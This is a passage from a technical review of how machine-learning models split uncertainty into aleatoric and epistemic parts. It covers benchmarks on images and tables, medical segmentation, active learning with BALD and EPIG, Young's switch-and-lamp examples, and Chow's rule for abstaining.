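Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) made the broadest comparison on images in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods, computed uncertainty from them in up to 14 ways, and tested the results on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and the much smaller CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they started every method from the same pretrained network, with five repetitions, and dropped one method because of memory and stability problems.

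Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic estimates. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Images that ranked high on one estimate usually ranked high on the other. A different formula gave similar results.

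Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a model should have more epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by correlating the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. The way total uncertainty is split probably contributes too. The epistemic and aleatoric estimates are both at least zero and add up to the total, so both must be small whenever a model is nearly certain. Having many easy images in a dataset will therefore raise the correlation.

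The benchmark then dropped the requirement that estimates come in pairs, and looked for the strongest estimator on each task.

| Task | Strongest methods | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting corrupted images | Mahalanobis distance | The method had trained on corruptions of the same severity |
| Matching annotators' disagreement | No clear winner | Almost all rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46 |
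| Ranking correct predictions above wrong ones | Evidential learning and posterior networks | The lead disappears among models of similar accuracy |
| Raising accuracy by withholding doubtful predictions | Nearly a tie | Few methods beat an ordinary network |
| Calibration | Laplace approximation and temperature scaling | Both use extra validation data |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the training examples in one of the network's internal layers, adjusting for their spread in each direction. It lost its lead when the corruptions were one step more severe than those it had trained on. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which also uses density in an internal layer, came last at detecting corrupted images, with an AUC of 0.675. This result limits the last section's advice to use density for spotting unfamiliar inputs. A slightly corrupted photograph may not be far from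 ordinary ones in that layer, even though corruption of this strength cut the model's accuracy by 27%.

Evidential learning's good results may be compatible with Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, even though it did worse there than an ordinary network at identifying predictions likely to be wrong. Mucsányi and colleagues found that evidential models ranked their predictions well but made more mistakes, so they lost their lead on any measure that also rewards accuracy.

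One pair of estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.15. It used Mahalanobis distance as the epistemic estimate and the entropy of an ordinary network as the aleatoric one. Mahalanobis distance also had no relation to annotators' disagreement, which is what we want from an epistemic estimate. The pair is promising, but a low correlation alone proves little, because two columns of random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Mahalanobis distance also worked well only on the kind of unfamiliar images it had trained on.

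The methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differed substantially for nine of the 13 tasks, so a method chosen from a benchmark on one dataset may not suit another. When the images were corrupted, the methods' ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones deteriorated along with accuracy on CIFAR-10 but hardly changed on ImageNet, even as accuracy fell below 25%.

### Building data with a known answer

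All of these tests are indirect because nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty of a real prediction. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* by using outcomes they generated themselves.

They first had to decide what the true answer is. Their definition starts from all the relationships between inputs and outcome that remain plausible after seeing the training data, each weighted by its probability. They call this the reference posterior, and it belongs to the data, not to the model under test. The posterior risk of a prediction is its average loss over those relationships. For squared error it has three parts:

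posterior risk = noise variance + variance of the plausible values + (prediction − average plausible value)²

The noise variance is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the other two terms together are the epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues call the last term the deployment gap, which is the error a model makes because it did not learn everything it could have learned from the data.

Suppose the noise at some input has a standard deviation of 2, the plausible values average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts 13. The posterior risk is then 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, of which 10 is epistemic. An ensemble whose members all predict values close to 13 might give an epistemic variance of 0.5, because it measures only how much its members' predictions differ. This happened to the networks that all missed the oscillating curve in the same way.

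The definition also differs from measuring how far the prediction is from the truth. If the true value happened to be 13, the model would have made no error, but only by luck, since the data pointed to 10. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model can't know that the prediction was lucky, so the epistemic uncertainty should still be high.

To make the definition usable, Wizgall and colleagues took 13 real tables of data, on subjects such as wine, diamonds and concrete, and threw away the outcomes. Then they carried out these steps:

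1. Draw a relationship at random from a known family. They used three: Gaussian processes (probability distributions over whole functions, here of various shapes), sums of decision trees, and small neural networks.
2. Calculate the outcome for each training input and add noise with a known variance. In one version the noise is the same everywhere, and in three others it varies with the input.
3. Work out which relationships in the family remain plausible given these training examples, and store 1,000 of them.

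In half of the tasks, the training set covered all kinds of input. In the other half, it left out the fifth of inputs farthest from the centre, so the models had to extrapolate. All the combinations together made 312 tasks, each repeated ten times. The researchers checked the third step by confirming that ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so.

### How 17 methods compared with the known answer

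Wizgall and colleagues gave each method only the training examples and calculated the rank correlation between its estimates and the true uncertainties. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

VLGP and SNGP-Het agreed best with both targets. VLGP uses one Gaussian process for the outcome and a second for the noise. SNGP-Het is a neural network with spectral normalisation, a last layer that approximates a Gaussian process, and an additional output for the noise. The worst two on epistemic uncertainty were an evidential network and DEUP, which trains a second network to predict the first one's errors.

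Every method's epistemic estimate followed the variance of the plausible values more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty. The methods missed the deployment gap, as expected, because they mostly measure their own spread.

When the true values are known, we can also tell how much correlation the two estimates should have. The true noise and the variance of the plausible values had an average rank correlation of 0.42 because, as in the formula σ²/*n*, the variance grows with the noise. Wizgall and colleagues subtract this true correlation from the correlation between the estimates and call the difference excess entanglement.

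| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess over the truth, leaving out the deployment gap | Excess over the truth, including the deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
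| Evidential decision trees (NGBoost-NIG) | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

By this standard, most methods are less entangled than the ImageNet figures suggest, at least when they predict numbers. The table also confirms that low correlation is a poor goal in itself. The deep ensemble had the lowest correlation of the seven methods, but VLGP and SNGP-Het came closer to the true uncertainties.

The perfect correlation in the last row has an algebraic cause. When an evidential method predicts a number, it outputs an aleatoric variance *a* and a positive quantity ν, and reports *a*/ν as the epistemic variance. Unless ν varies a lot between inputs, the two estimates rise and fall together. The training data also can't determine ν. If the total variance is 10, a ν of 1 splits it into 5 aleatoric and 5 epistemic, and a ν of 9 splits it into 9 and 1. Both splits give the same distribution of outcomes, so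 they fit the data equally well. The penalty added during training therefore determines ν, and it pushes ν down wherever the noise is large, which raises the epistemic estimate there.

VLGP's small excess may have a different cause, which Wizgall and colleagues suggest but have not tested. The method estimates a distribution for the noise variance as well as for the outcome, and it reports the average of the noise variance over that distribution. Where data are scarce, the distribution widens and the average rises, even if the best guess about the noise stays the same. For example, if the logarithm of the noise variance has a variance of one, the aleatoric estimate is 65% higher. If this is the cause, it is one way an aleatoric estimate can go wrong outside the training data.

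### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues used the same models to find out whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair test of epistemic uncertainty. They trained each method on white wines, described by eleven chemical measurements, and checked whether its epistemic estimate was higher for red wines than for other white wines.

At first the detection test agreed well with their own ranking. VLGP had an AUC of 0.979, SNGP-Het 0.976 and the deep ensemble 0.968. But distance from the training data, used without a model, scored 0.982, because red wines are far from white ones.

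They then kept only red and white wines at the same distance from the training data. These red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements, and their true epistemic uncertainty was higher than that of the white wines. A classifier trained to tell red from white reached an AUC of 0.954. The deep ensemble now had the highest AUC of the methods, at only 0.666, while SNGP-Het fell to 0.547 and VLGP to 0.534, hardly better than guessing. The methods' ranking was no longer clearly related to how well they estimated epistemic uncertainty among white wines.

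A good result on one set of unfamiliar inputs is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another. Distance-based methods can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as an age and a blood pressure that are each common among patients but rarely occur together. Ensembles are somewhat better at detecting these combinations. Someone who expects both kinds of unfamiliar input could compute both estimates and take a warning from either seriously.

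### Practical advice, and how far it applies

For tables of numbers, the results favour SNGP-Het or VLGP if the aim is to rank predictions by each kind of uncertainty. Spectral normalisation can help those who prefer to keep an ordinary neural network. It raised the correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty by about 0.1 for methods that read epistemic uncertainty from a single network's internal layer, such as the Laplace approximation, but made no difference to ensembles or dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions.

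The number of predictions limits how high the rank correlation can get. With ten ensemble members, the variance between them is so noisy that the correlation can't get much above 0.7, however good the members are. With 128 runs of dropout, the limit is about 0.97. Part of the ensembles' shortfall here may therefore come from having so few members.

The choice of relationships may have favored the top-ranked methods. Gaussian processes suit smooth relationships, and two of the three families produce mostly smooth ones. Tree-based methods rose about four places when the true relationships were also made of trees. Still, the same methods ranked highest and lowest in all three families. The benchmark covers only predictions of numbers from fairly small tables, so it can't show which method is best for classifying images.

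Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the estimates. An epistemic estimate that is a hundred times too small can have a perfect rank correlation if it puts the inputs in the right order, but adding it to the aleatoric estimate gives a total that leaves out almost all of the epistemic uncertainty.

### Medical images, and epistemic estimates that shrink

Size is the main problem in the study by Christensen and colleagues, who tested networks that mark out a structure in a medical image pixel by pixel. They combined four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five treatments of epistemic uncertainty, which gave 19 combinations because one is impossible. The images were lung scans, scans of throat tumours and photographs of the retina, with outlines by four or five specialists for each.

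Each kind of uncertainty had a task it should be best at: epistemic uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar images, aleatoric uncertainty at matching disagreement between the specialists, and total uncertainty at indicating how often the model is right. The study scores a combination by whether the estimate that theory recommends beats the alternative. The score is zero for a tie and at most 1. For example, an AUC of 0.8 against 0.6 would give 0.18. Christensen and colleagues warn that this doesn't directly measure dependence between the estimates, since one may do better on a task for other reasons.

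The recommended estimate performed best in most cases. An ensemble of five ordinary networks was the best choice overall, with an average rank of 1.6 out of 19 on the throat scans and 2.5 on the retina photographs. The more elaborate models of aleatoric uncertainty rarely improved results enough to justify their extra complexity, although an ensemble of diffusion models, which generate many possible outlines, was slightly better on the lung scans. There were also signs that the two estimates were mixed, because without an ensemble, success at detecting unfamiliar images depended partly on the aleatoric method, which should have had no effect.

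In every combination that modelled epistemic uncertainty, the epistemic estimate averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, even on unfamiliar images, so the total was almost the same as the aleatoric estimate. Christensen and colleagues call this epistemic collapse and cite Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) and Kirsch (2025), who found that epistemic estimates can vanish as networks grow. Kirsch attributes this to a large network already behaving like an ensemble of smaller ones. The average of 100 independent guesses has a hundredth of the variance of a single guess, so several such averages will agree closely even when the individual guesses are poor.

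If that is right, a low epistemic estimate from a very large network may reflect the network's size more than what it has learned. The segmentation study doesn't test this, because all its networks were about the same size. The collapse was less severe in its ensembles than with dropout, probably because the ensemble members trained separately. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant before adding it to the total did not help.

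### Training the two estimates on separate targets

The methods so far compute both estimates from the same predictions. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, argue that this is why the two estimates are hard to separate. They cite a proof that different mixtures of ignorance and ambiguity can lead to the same predicted probabilities. When that happens, no formula applied to those probabilities can tell the mixtures apart. The argument is strongest for a single set of probabilities, because an ensemble also has its members' separate predictions. Those predictions are why the two spam filters with 0.99 and 0.01 looked different from the two with 0.5.

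They instead give each kind of uncertainty its own part of the network and its own training target. They build this into a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can understand and then predicts the answer from them. For a restaurant review, one concept might be whether the writer liked the food. Several annotators label each concept, and they may disagree about a phrase such as "interesting food".

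One part of the network learns to predict how much the annotators disagree. If three of five annotators call a concept positive and two call it unknown, its target is the entropy of that split, 0.97 bits. Another part learns to predict how wrong the model's concept predictions are, and the predicted error sets the size of a credal set around each prediction. The two parts use separate parameters and the layers below them stay fixed, so training one can't alter the other. Mukherjee and colleagues prove this, but they add that two parts trained separately can still give correlated or meaningless estimates.

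In their training runs, the correlation between the two estimates stayed above 0.7 for the standard methods but settled near zero for theirs within 10 to 20 passes through the data. Separating the estimates reduced accuracy little or not at all across five datasets. The aleatoric estimate tracked how much the annotators disagreed, while the epistemic estimate was more sensitive to prediction errors and to the amount of data. They sometimes add a penalty on correlation, but report that the correlation falls substantially without it.

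There are reasons to be cautious about the epistemic estimate. Suppose 60% of annotators would label a concept yes, the recorded label is yes, and the model gives yes a probability of 60%. By Mukherjee and colleagues' definition, the epistemic uncertainty is zero because the model's probabilities match the true ones. But the training target is based on the gap between the prediction and the label, which is 0.4. For a concept everybody agrees on, a correct model would have a gap of zero. The target therefore includes some of the ambiguity it is meant to exclude. A correlation near zero between the two estimates may also be too low. If ambiguous inputs are rarer in the data, as in ImageNet, the true uncertainties are correlated and good estimates should be too.

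The method needs several labels for the same input, or some other record of how the answers vary, and most datasets have neither. DEUP, one of the two weakest methods in the benchmark with known answers, also trains a separate network to predict errors, but it had no repeated outcomes from which to learn how the noise varies. The benchmark's version subtracts the same amount of noise everywhere, so where the noise is above average, the excess is counted as epistemic uncertainty. It also had only a fifth of the training data for learning about errors, which probably hurt its results too.

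Success on data with annotator labels is therefore most likely to carry over to tasks where people could label the same input again, such as reading scans or sorting messages. It is less likely to carry over to predicting whether a borrower will default or a patient will recover, because each of those outcomes happens only once and asking more people about it would measure their opinions. Where repeated labeling is possible, a project that can't afford it for the whole training set could still pay several annotators to label a few hundred cases and use those as a test.

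## Choosing what to change: more data, different data, new measurements or another model

Even good estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty don't determine what to do about a doubtful prediction. High epistemic uncertainty can call for more data, different data or another kind of model, while high aleatoric uncertainty can call for a new measurement or better labels. Choosing among these remedies requires a few more observations, most of them easy to make.

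### Five remedies

*JUCAL* gives the example of a model that uses only a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Aleatoric uncertainty is high because many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes. Recording each house's location would explain much of the difference, but adding more records without the location would not.

The same model could also have other faults. If it has learned from only 200 sales, more records of the same kind should help. If all the records come from cities and the prediction is for a farmhouse, it needs records of rural sales. If some estate agents record the date of the offer and others the date of completion, identical sales can get different labels, so the agents should agree on one date. If mid-priced houses sell fastest but the model can only represent a steady rise or fall with price, it needs a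 different model class.

| Remedy | Observation that points to it | How the observation can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same data | The error on new cases is still falling as the training set grows | The average can fall while the error on a rare group stays put |
| Data from elsewhere | Few training examples resemble the doubtful input | The model may extrapolate correctly anyway |
| New input variables | Cases with the same recorded inputs have different outcomes, even after someone checks the labels | With many inputs, hardly any two cases match exactly |
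| Cleaner labels | People give the same case different labels | The case may be truly ambiguous |
| Another model class | A more flexible model makes fewer errors with the same data | The flexible model may need more data before it does better |

When several rows fit, the modeller can try each remedy on a small scale. Looking up the locations of a few hundred houses, or checking the dates of a few hundred sales, takes much less work than redoing the whole dataset. If the error on the same test cases hardly changes, that remedy is probably not worth applying to the rest of the data.

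Cleaner labels can sometimes reduce uncertainty in the data. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) points out that annotators' guidelines influence how much their labels vary, so better guidelines can reduce the variation. It treats where an uncertainty comes from and whether it can be reduced as separate questions. But guidelines can also hide ambiguity. If annotators must label "interesting food" as praise, they will agree, but the reviewer's opinion will still be unclear.

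A modeller who is short of data can also build in stronger assumptions, which *JUCAL* describes as one way to reduce epistemic uncertainty. For example, the modeller might assume that a lower price never makes a house slower to sell. Such an assumption can replace a lot of data, but only if it is true.

### More labels or another measurement

*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure, ALMA, for making part of this choice. ALMA starts with the cheapest measurement and uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible classes. If the set contains one class, ALMA accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it compares the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty estimates for that case. If the epistemic estimate is at least as large, it acquires labels for similar cases and retrains the model. If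 the aleatoric estimate is larger, it acquires the next measurement. If the measurements run out before the set narrows to one class, ALMA gives no reliable prediction.

The reasoning behind the second option is sound because a new measurement can't increase the true aleatoric uncertainty on average. The average reduction equals the information that the measurement adds about the outcome beyond what the earlier measurements gave, so a test that only repeats what the doctor already knows doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

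Hoarau and colleagues demonstrate this with hospital records. They started with basic facts such as age, weight and blood pressure, then added blood tests, and then microbiological cultures. The table gives the model's recall at each stage, which is the share of patients with each disease whom the model identified.

| Disease | Basic facts | With blood tests | With cultures as well |
|---|---|---|---|
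| *E. coli* infection | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| *Pseudomonas* infection | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| Alcoholic cirrhosis | 1% | 59% | 62% |
| Hypertension | 21% | 30% | 27% |
| Hyperlipidemia (high blood fats) | 77% | 66% | 67% |

Cultures are essential for finding the infections but add little for cirrhosis and nothing for hypertension. The fall in recall for hyperlipidemia doesn't contradict the theory, because a model with little information may predict one disease for many patients, which gives high recall for that disease but also many false alarms.

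A new measurement can also improve accuracy far more than extra labels. In another experiment, on identifying insects, a model that used DNA sequences was right 84.5% of the time after training on 1,000 examples, while one that used photographs and geographical information was right only 59.0% of the time after training on 20,000.

These experiments show that both remedies can work, but they are weaker evidence that ALMA chooses well between them. The insect and hospital-record models were trained on random samples of increasing size, so nobody tested whether labelling the cases ALMA selects would have worked better. ALMA also assumes that the two estimates are on the same scale, which Hoarau and colleagues call a reasonable default. In the medical images that Christensen and colleagues studied, the epistemic estimate averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric one. With estimates like these,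 ALMA would order another test for nearly every doubtful case, even when the model needed more training data instead.

In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) compare each uncertainty estimate with its own median rather than with the other estimate. They recommend collecting training data for restaurant reviews with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. Their model was right about only 56.6% of these reviews, against 78.8% of those where both estimates were low. The high-epistemic reviews are therefore a sensible place to look for gaps in the training data, but the study didn't collect more data to see whether accuracy improved.

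They also used a concept bottleneck model, and tried replacing some of its predicted concepts with the correct ones. Correcting the concepts with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for those with the highest epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that when people can correct only some concepts, they should start with the ambiguous ones. The result is hard to interpret because the paper describes replacing five concepts per review, but this dataset has only four. Replacing all four should have given the same result whichever type of uncertainty was used to choose them. A second dataset with 20 concepts showed an even larger difference, but its concept labels came from a language model.

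### Active learning

Someone who decides to buy more labels still has to choose which cases to label. Active learning chooses them using the model's uncertainty. The modeller trains the model on a few labelled cases, scores its uncertainty on a pool of unlabelled ones, pays for labels on the most uncertain ones, and retrains. The modeller repeats this until the model is good enough or the money runs out.

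The simplest score for choosing which cases to label is total uncertainty, but it can waste labels. If an outcome is as random as a fair coin flip, its total uncertainty stays at one bit no matter how many similar cases the modeller labels, so they may keep choosing more of them. Scoring by epistemic uncertainty avoids this.

The usual rule, BALD, comes from *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). It chooses the input whose label should give the most information about the model's parameters. Its score is the mutual information that an ensemble or a Bayesian network already provides as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

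If the two spam filters from earlier both give an email a 50% chance of being spam, its label can't help show which filter is right, so the score is zero. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the score is high, because a label of "spam" would make the first filter 99 times as likely to be right as the second, if both were equally likely to be right beforehand. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) uses the rule to choose which galaxies people should label.

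BALD originally assumed that the model retrains after every label, which takes too long for large neural networks. People therefore usually label a batch of the highest-scoring inputs at once. If the pool contains ten near-copies of an email, all ten can get high scores even though labeling one would be enough. *BatchBALD* (2019) scores the batch as a whole to avoid labeling repeats.

A label can also teach a model a lot about its parameters without much improving the predictions that matter. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) tested this by adding inputs of pure random noise, which made up 20% of the data. BALD selected them more often than the paper's own method did. Data are scarce around such inputs, so labeling one gives a lot of new information about the parameters, but it's unlikely to improve predictions on the inputs the model will be used for.

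*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to BALD not accounting for which inputs are likely. The paper proposes EPIG, which scores a label by how much information it is expected to give about the model's predictions. EPIG produced better predictions than BALD across a range of datasets and models.

BALD, which chooses labels by mutual information, nevertheless works well in many cases, even though mutual information poorly predicts the long-run effect of more data. In tests reported in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, total entropy better predicted how far uncertainty would eventually fall, but choosing labels by mutual information produced better models. The paper suggests that mutual information is better at predicting what the next label will reveal, which is all that active learning requires. An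 epistemic estimate can therefore be useful for choosing the next label even if it doesn't reliably predict how much uncertainty further labels will remove.

The same paper argues that the reducible part of uncertainty depends on the policy for collecting data. In the extreme case, a bad policy never reduces it.

### When more of the same data cannot help

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. A box with a switch and a lamp works the same way. With the switch down, the lamp comes on at random half the time. With the switch up, it is either always on or always off, depending on a hidden wire whose connection the maker chose by tossing a coin. All the training data were collected with the switch down, and the task is to predict whether the lamp will be on when the switch is up.

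The one bit of uncertainty about the answer is all epistemic, because anyone who could see the wire would know what the lamp will do. A single observation with the switch up would remove it, but even a million with the switch down would not reduce it, because the lamp's behaviour there doesn't depend on the wire.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain for someone who knew all the hidden facts. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with enough data from the present source. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from another source. To put numbers on the two epistemic kinds, let *U* be the epistemic uncertainty now, *S* the lowest value it can reach with unlimited data from the present source, and *W* the lowest it can reach with a wider choice of sources. Then

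sample-reducible part = *U* − *S*

mechanism-reducible part = *S* − *W*

For the box, *U* and *S* are both one bit and *W* is zero, so the whole bit is mechanism-reducible.

The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty therefore conflicts with a common definition of it. The measure is mutual information, here between the hidden wire and the answer, and it counts the whole bit as epistemic. Under the definition, epistemic uncertainty disappears with more training data, but none of this uncertainty does. Calling it aleatoric instead would contradict the measure, whose aleatoric part is zero. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition in every case.

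BALD would give a score of zero to observations with the switch down and one bit to an observation with the switch up, so it would choose correctly if its pool contained a switch-up case. If someone filled the pool from the same source as the training data, it would contain only switch-down cases and BALD would fail.

### The box with errors

In a noisier version, when the switch is up, the lamp's state matches the wiring only nine times in ten. Young measures uncertainty in nats, which use natural logarithms, so one bit is 0.693 nats. Of that total, 0.325 nats are aleatoric uncertainty caused by the errors. The other 0.368 are epistemic, and again no number of observations with the switch down reduces them.

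Young proves that after *k* observations with the switch up, the epistemic uncertainty is on average at most 0.6^*k*, where 0.6 is 2√(0.1 × 0.9). If the lamp errs more often, the base 0.6 is replaced by a number closer to one, and the bound falls more slowly. This case is simple enough that we can also calculate the exact average.

| Switch-up observations | Epistemic uncertainty left (nats) | Young's upper bound |
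|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.006 |

The bound is loose, but it correctly shows that the uncertainty falls quickly. One observation from the right place removes 60% of it, and five remove nearly 97%.

Real training data often include a few cases from the right place. Suppose one observation in a thousand has the switch up. With unlimited data the epistemic uncertainty would then disappear, so the measure and the definition no longer conflict. But Young proves that at least a quarter of it remains for as long as

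*n* × 0.001 × (1 − 2 × 0.1)² ≤ ½

where *n* is the number of observations, which means up to about 780 of them. The exact figure is worse than this guarantee. There is a 46% chance that 780 observations include none with the switch up, and on average about 64% of the epistemic uncertainty remains. Collecting five switch-up observations this way would take about 5,000 observations, whereas someone who can reach the switch needs only five.

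### Can data from the wrong place do harm?

Young also derives an exact formula for the value of an observation:

fall in epistemic uncertainty = information about the hidden fact − information it would still give about that fact if we already knew the outcome

BALD uses only the first term. The second can make the result negative. Suppose someone tosses two coins. One is the hidden fact, the other is the outcome we want to predict, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, the epistemic uncertainty is zero, because seeing the hidden coin would tell us nothing about the outcome. After the report, it is one bit, because seeing the hidden coin would tell us the outcome.

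The outcome is no harder to predict, though, because total uncertainty is one bit both before and after the report. The bit has changed from aleatoric to epistemic, which is good news because someone could now remove it.

The same caution applies to Young's second example, where the model predicts a curve outside the range of its training data. The epistemic term rose from 0.0115 nats with two training points to 0.0145 with 32. Young concludes that paying for such data has at most zero value. That is true for the epistemic term, but the formula counts as aleatoric all the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the hidden fact. This includes uncertainty about the curve itself, which more data can reduce. With exact calculations like these, more data never increase total uncertainty on average. Someone who cares about the prediction as a whole should therefore choose data by how much the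 data reveal about the outcome, as EPIG does.

### Two theorems about ensembles

Young proves that in one kind of training, an ensemble's members eventually agree about the box, so someone with only an ensemble can't always rely on them to disagree.

In this kind of training, the networks practise on many boxes, each with its own randomly connected wire. They learn to predict what the lamp will do with the switch up from a record of what it did with the switch down. That record contains no information about the wire, so the best prediction is always 50%, and every well-trained network learns to give it. Because the networks agree, the entropy formula classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric. Anyone relying on the formula would stop collecting data, even though one observation could settle the question.

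The theorem assumes that there is a single best prediction, that the networks can represent it, and that longer training brings every network closer to it from any random starting point. The measure of disagreement must also be bounded, change smoothly with the predictions, and equal zero when the networks agree. Under these assumptions, disagreement shrinks to zero with longer training, although the epistemic uncertainty is unchanged.

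Young checked this with ensembles of eight small networks on the version with errors. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368. If an ensemble had represented the uncertainty properly, half its members would have predicted 10% and the other half 90%.

The other theorem covers training on one fixed dataset that doesn't determine all the model's weights. Suppose a linear model has two features, but the second is zero in every training example. Training sets the first weight and leaves the second at its random starting value. The members of an ensemble will then disagree about any input where the second feature isn't zero, by an amount that depends on how widely the modeller spread the starting values.

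In general, if the starting weights have a standard deviation of α and the true weights come from a distribution with a standard deviation of τ, then

ensemble variance / true epistemic variance = (α/τ)²

With τ = 1, the estimate is 100 times too small if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 100 times too large if they have a standard deviation of 10. The theorem assumes more features than examples, labels without noise, and training by small steps until the model fits every example exactly. In Young's experiment with 60 features, 20 examples and 256 members, the measured variance typically differed from the formula by 1.9%. It matched the true epistemic variance only where α, the standard deviation of the starting weights, equaled τ.

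Young takes the two theorems to mean that disagreement reflects the training procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty, but this is too strong for the linear model. The ratio is the same for every input, so if all the true weights come from the same distribution, the ensemble still ranks inputs perfectly. Active learning uses only the ranking, so it would be unaffected. A procedure like ALMA, which compares the epistemic estimate with the aleatoric one, could make serious errors.

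Most practical ensembles lie between the two situations, as Young acknowledges. In the tests by Wizgall and colleagues, ensembles' epistemic estimates still correlated positively with the truth, so disagreement has some value despite the theorems.

### What "reducible" has meant

One could defend the usual definition by saying that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same, and there is good evidence for this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that ignorance can "in principle be reduced on the basis of additional information". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that infinite data remove epistemic uncertainty if they come from the right distribution, including underexplored regions. ICLR Blogposts also gives training data from new regions as its example of how to reduce it. On any of these readings, the uncertainty about the box is epistemic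 and there is no contradiction.

Young replies that anyone who makes this defence concedes the main point, because reducibility then depends on which data someone can collect. Young adds that people often act on the narrower meaning, whatever they would say if asked. Some active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the usual source. Researchers test estimators by checking that the epistemic estimate falls as the training set grows, and at least one popular estimator has this fall built into its formula.

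The defence seems right about the definition. Kendall and Gal did describe epistemic uncertainty as something "explained away given enough data", but a reader can easily take "enough" to include data from the right places. The inputs still have to stay fixed, but the examples can come from anywhere.

Young is right about practice, however. Someone who takes "epistemic" to mean "collect more data" will waste money on the box, and neither a single epistemic figure nor a calibration check will reveal the mistake. Over many boxes, the lamp is on half the time when the switch is up, so a prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated.

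### Finding out whether the source is wrong

Young proposes a test of whether data from the present source contain any information about the hidden fact. If they don't, adding more of them can't lower the epistemic uncertainty on average. So if the uncertainty falls significantly as the training set grows, the source must be of some use. In simulations at a 5% significance level, the test found a fall in all ten trials where the data were informative and in none of the ten where they weren't.

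The test can show that a source is useful, but not that it is useless. If the uncertainty stays flat, the source may just be slow to reduce it, like the data with one switch-up case in a thousand. The test also requires the true epistemic uncertainty, which Young could calculate only because the simulations specified every possibility in advance. An ordinary model would need a reliable estimate instead, which ensemble disagreement may not provide.

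A more practical check is to collect a few labelled cases of the doubtful kind, such as two dozen farmhouse sales for the model trained on city houses. The modeller can then add half of them to the training data and measure the error on the other half. If this reduces the error but adding more city sales doesn't, the modeller should look for more rural data. If neither helps, the modeller should next check the labels, the input variables and the model class.

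## Setting a threshold for acting, abstaining or asking a person

Getting better data or a better model may take months, but someone has to decide today what to do with a doubtful prediction. They can act on it, abstain by withholding it, or pass the case to a person. The choice depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Henning gives the example of a 20% chance of rain, which matters more to someone planning a wedding than to someone planning a walk.

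### Chow's rule

The standard rule for abstaining comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on it from the 1950s. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs *c*. If the most probable class has a probability of *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so answering is cheaper when

*p* > 1 − *c*

With *c* = 0.2, the model answers only when *p* is above 80%. Values of 88% and 96% therefore lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. The probabilities only have to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the cut-off.

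With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so abstaining is never worthwhile if its penalty is 0.5 or more. The penalty can also differ from case to case, for example because a specialist is harder to reach at night. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule that uses each case's penalty.

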